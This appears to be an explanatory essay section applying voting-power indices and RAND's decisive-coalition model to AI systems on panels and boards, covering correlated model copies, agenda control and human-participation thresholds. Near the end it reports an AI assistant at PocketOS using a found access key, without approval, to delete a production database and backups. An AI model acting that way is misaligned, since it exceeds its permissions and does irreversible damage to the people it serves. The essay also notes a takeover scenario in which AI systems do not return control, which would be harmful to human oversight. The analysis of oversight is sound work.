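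The Penrose–Banzhaf figures in the table add up to 1.25 and the Shapley–Shubik figures to 1. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) explains that the totals differ because the Banzhaf calculation weights every coalition equally, while the Shapley calculation weights coalitions by size. Some researchers rescale the Banzhaf figures to add up to 1, as *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) does for the International Monetary Fund. Rescaling would give each member of the panel 1/3 and hide that each is pivotal half the time.

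In *Voting power measurement*, Felsenthal and Machover (2005) argue that researchers reinvented the idea of voting power several times and came to confuse influence over a result with a share in a fixed prize. They consider it a mistake to treat influence as something that adds up. The unscaled Penrose–Banzhaf index is the better measure of how much a human can change, so the rest of this section uses it.

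Calculating voting power can be slow, because each extra member doubles the number of coalitions. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) gives a shortcut for groups of AI classifiers that each vote for a label. The shortcut treats classifiers that chose the same label as interchangeable, so it can count coalitions without listing them.

### When several votes come from one model

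Both indices depend only on the rules, but each matches a member's real chance of being pivotal only if the others vote in a particular way. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) cites the mathematician Philip Straffin for this result. The Penrose–Banzhaf index matches that chance if each of the others votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way. The Shapley–Shubik index matches it if everyone shares the same probability of voting "yes", which could be anything from 0 to 1.

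Giving panel seats to AI systems can break these assumptions:

| Who sits on the panel | Minimal coalitions with no human | A human's index | A human's chance of being pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 0 of 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two humans and one AI | 0 of 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One human and two AIs that vote independently | 1 of 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One human and two AIs that always agree | 1 of 3 | 1/2 | 0 |

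In the last row, both AI systems run the same model, so they always vote the same way and form a majority. The human's vote never changes the result, although her index is still 1/2. If the two systems agreed on only 95% of appeals, her vote would decide the other 5%.

But frequent agreement does not show that she has lost control. Most appeals are clear, so three careful officers would also agree on most of them. The greater danger is that the systems make the same mistakes. Suppose each system is wrong on 5% of appeals and she is always right. If the systems' errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.25% of appeals, and on the rest she and at least one system form a correct majority. If the systems are copies that make identical errors, the panel is wrong on 5% of appeals, and she can't correct any of those errors.

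AI agents can coordinate by accident, without communicating. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), each agent had an identifying number and decided whether to participate in a group task. The group did best if a target fraction took part. Agents running on three models, including two versions of Google's Gemini Flash, tended to participate if their number was below a cutoff based on the target. Their participation rate was 62 to 80 percentage points higher when this rule predicted participation than when it did not. Agents with the same number would therefore tend to make the same choice.

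AI systems bought from different suppliers may not be independent, since two products can run on the same underlying model. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. They warn that a failure in one of these services could cause failures at many companies at once.

In a larger group, copies of one model can dominate well before they hold a majority. The next table shows this for a board of nine that decides by majority, assuming that the humans vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way.

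| Seats held by copies of one model | Minimal coalitions with only humans | Minimal coalitions with no human | Chance that a given human is pivotal | Chance that the model is pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | 0 | 27% | – |
| 1 | 56 | 0 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 21 | 0 | 23% | 55% |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 16% | 78% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 6% | 94% |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 100% |

With four seats, the model needs the support of only one of the five humans, so it determines the result 94% of the time. If the AI systems voted independently, a human's chance of being pivotal would be 27% in every row.

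An auditor who watched for decisive coalitions without humans would find none until the fifth seat passed from a human to an AI system, and by then the humans would have no influence left. The number of human-only decisive coalitions falls much sooner, but it falls equally fast whether the AI systems are copies or independent. Counting all copies of a model as one member would be better. However, real people often vote alike, and five humans who agree still outvote the four copies, so the 94% is too high for many boards.

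### The RAND model

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses decisive coalitions to track whether people can still shape collective outcomes. It draws on *social choice theory*, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. Moon and Boudreaux add AI systems to groups of human decision-makers and study how small changes affect who can decide. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same theory to study how society could collectively control AI.

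Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions
- the size of the minimal coalitions
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, including how many of their members are human.

They also describe three ways in which AI can reduce human agency. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer humans take part in decisions. In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems become members of the groups that decide. In *AI agenda control*, AI systems shape which options reach the human decision-makers.

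In September 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system called SKAI a seat on its board, a real case of AI enfranchisement. The fund's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), describes SKAI as an independent member with voting rights. The fund's *Board of Directors* lists it as one of eight members, and its *Annual Report 2025* reports that SKAI participated in six meetings.

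If each member has one vote and a decision needs five votes, SKAI belongs to 35 of the 56 minimal coalitions. Its index is 35/128 = 0.27, the same as each human's, and no decision can pass without at least four humans. SKAI also analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. If the human directors rely on that analysis, it could influence far more decisions than SKAI's own vote does, but the coalitions would be the same.

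### The end state and Arrow's dictator

Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This is closely related to the "dictator" in a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one:

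1. The rule works for any rankings people might have.
2. The result is always a ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. How the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two.
5. There is no *dictator*, a person whose strict preferences the group always shares.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Any rule that meets the first four therefore has a dictator, one person who alone is a decisive coalition for every choice.

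The end state can also be an *oligarchy*, in which the single minimal coalition has several members. The philosopher Allan Gibbard weakened the second condition so that ties need not carry over, which means A can tie with B and B with C without A tying with C. The rules that then meet Arrow's first four conditions are all oligarchies, counting a dictatorship as an oligarchy with one member. The group prefers A to B whenever all the oligarchs do, but never when any oligarch prefers B to A.

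An oligarchy may consist entirely of humans. If a jury must be unanimous, its only minimal coalition is the whole jury, which is decisive for every verdict. Every juror has a veto, so nobody would call this a loss of human control. A judge sitting alone also fits the description of the end state. We therefore learn little from the number of minimal coalitions until we know who belongs to them.

Arrow's theorem concerns which rules are possible, so it does not predict that groups will drift towards dictatorship. Majority voting avoids a dictator by failing the second condition, since it can produce cycles. A group that accepts the possibility of cycles can keep using majority voting.

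If we count copies as one member, the appeals panel with two copies of the same model has already reached the end state, but the benefits office could reverse this by giving one seat back to a person. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why a wider loss of control might be irreversible. The AI systems in control might not return it, people might lack the skills to take over, and removing AI from many institutions would be costly and complex.

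These claims are plausible, but they do not follow from the structure of the coalitions. To judge whether a change is permanent, an auditor also has to find out who can change the rules. Kazakhstan's government is the fund's only shareholder and decides who sits on the board, so people could take back control even from a board made up of AI systems, as long as they controlled the government and had the skills to run the fund.

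### Setting the agenda

An AI system without a vote can sometimes determine the result by choosing the order in which people vote. Suppose the appeals panel can award full payment, part payment or nothing, and its members rank the options as follows:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Full | Part | Nothing |
| Second | Part | Nothing | Full |
| Third | Nothing | Full | Part |

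In votes between two options, full payment beats part payment, part payment beats no payment, and no payment beats full payment, each by 2–1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same pattern to show that the path to a decision can change the result. If the scheduling software holds the vote between full and part payment first, full payment wins but then loses to no payment, which is the final result. Starting with part payment against no payment leads to full payment, and starting with no payment against full payment leads to part payment.

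The software can therefore bring about any result. Yet only humans vote, every minimal coalition is a pair of humans, and each member's index is 1/2. An auditor who applied the coalition metrics only to the votes would find no loss of human power.

Such cycles require an unusual mix of preferences, but removing options works whatever people prefer. Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms because people would not know about the options the AI had excluded.

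One way to include the software's influence is to consider every possible outcome, including those where an appeal never reaches the panel. Suppose the software screens appeals, and the panel hears only those that pass. A successful appeal then needs approval from the software and two humans, so the software belongs to every minimal coalition for upholding an appeal. Each human's index falls from 1/2 to 1/4, while the software's is 1/2, twice that of any panel member.

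That calculation treats the software as equally likely to pass or block an appeal, which may be far from the truth. To measure the software's actual effect, the office could send the panel a random sample of the appeals it blocked. If the panel upheld 30 out of 100, the screening would be changing many results. If the panel upheld none, the software would mainly be saving time. Human clerks also screen cases, so the office should test their screening the same way before concluding that AI has reduced the panel's power.

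### Organisations that decide without voting

Moon and Boudreaux say their metrics apply to a wide variety of decision-making processes. The metrics are easiest to apply where written rules specify who votes, but most of the benefits office's decisions involve no vote. Under the office's formal rules, the caseworker alone is decisive for each application. A decisive coalition of one is normal in a hierarchy, and here it looks the same in the slip, rubber-stamp, agreeing and capped variants.

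An auditor could apply these measures to what people actually do instead of to the formal rules. In the rubber-stamp variant, the model would then be the only decisive member. But to find this out, the auditor would have to estimate the recommendation's interventional effect. In 2003, Shapley and his student Xingwei Hu extended the Shapley–Shubik index to hierarchies. The extended index can represent chains of command, but organisation charts rarely show who habitually defers to whom.

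An AI system can also have powers that the formal rules don't mention. The Washington Stand's *When the Machine Decides* (2026) describes an AI assistant that was trying to fix a login error at the company PocketOS. The assistant found an access key in an unrelated file and, without anyone's approval, used it to delete the company's production database and backups in nine seconds. The company eventually recovered the database. The key made the assistant decisive by itself over whether the data was deleted, so an audit of decisive coalitions has to cover passwords and permissions as well as job titles.

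### Minimum human participation

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. The minimum would depend on what each area needs for decisions to be legitimate and reversible.

The simplest requirement would be that every decisive coalition include at least one human. When a group must choose between two options, and extra support never hurts an option, this is equivalent to guaranteeing that the humans win whenever they all agree. If they could all agree and still lose, the AI systems opposing them would be a decisive coalition with no human in it.

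A panel of two humans and one AI that decides by majority vote meets this requirement, because the AI's vote affects the outcome only when the humans disagree. A panel with one human and two AIs meets it only if the human can overrule both AIs, which would make their votes advisory.

The guarantee is weaker if the group can decline to act. If firing a weapon needs approval from both a human and an AI, every coalition that can fire it includes a human, but the AI can block the firing even when every human wants it. Policymakers would need to say whether the requirement covers blocking an action as well as taking one.

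The requirement also doesn't show whether the humans in a coalition change any outcomes. Suppose one of the two humans on the panel always copies the AI. That human and the AI win every vote together, so the other human is never pivotal, yet the panel still formally meets the requirement.

The voting record would not show who was copying whom. The Encyclopedia describes Zelig, a man with no preferences of his own, who adopts those of whoever is closest. On a committee of three that votes by majority, he and the person he copies always form a majority, so the group always shares his preferences. He therefore meets Arrow's definition of a dictator, although he is a follower. Arrow's first condition excludes such cases because it requires the rule to cover situations where the dictator disagrees with everyone else.

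An AI system that always copied one human's vote would be in Zelig's position. To tell whether the AI was copying the human or the human was copying the AI, an auditor could change the information that one of them receives and see whether the other's vote changes too.

Public discussion has sometimes overstated what RAND proposed. The Washington Stand, an advocacy outlet, calls on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set *enforceable* thresholds and says that RAND specifically recommends this. In the RAND report, Moon and Boudreaux suggest only that policymakers consider thresholds, and that bodies such as NIST could include the composition of coalitions when they measure AI risk. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), published two months later, still calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment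 in military AI.

Boudreaux says RAND is developing *agency audits* to estimate how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. The results will depend on the model's role, since the same model could advise a caseworker, screen appeals or vote on a panel. Boudreaux recommends tracking changes in how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles.

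Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making if needed. The benefits office could test this by switching off the model for a week and having a separate panel check how many applications the caseworker completed and how many she decided correctly.
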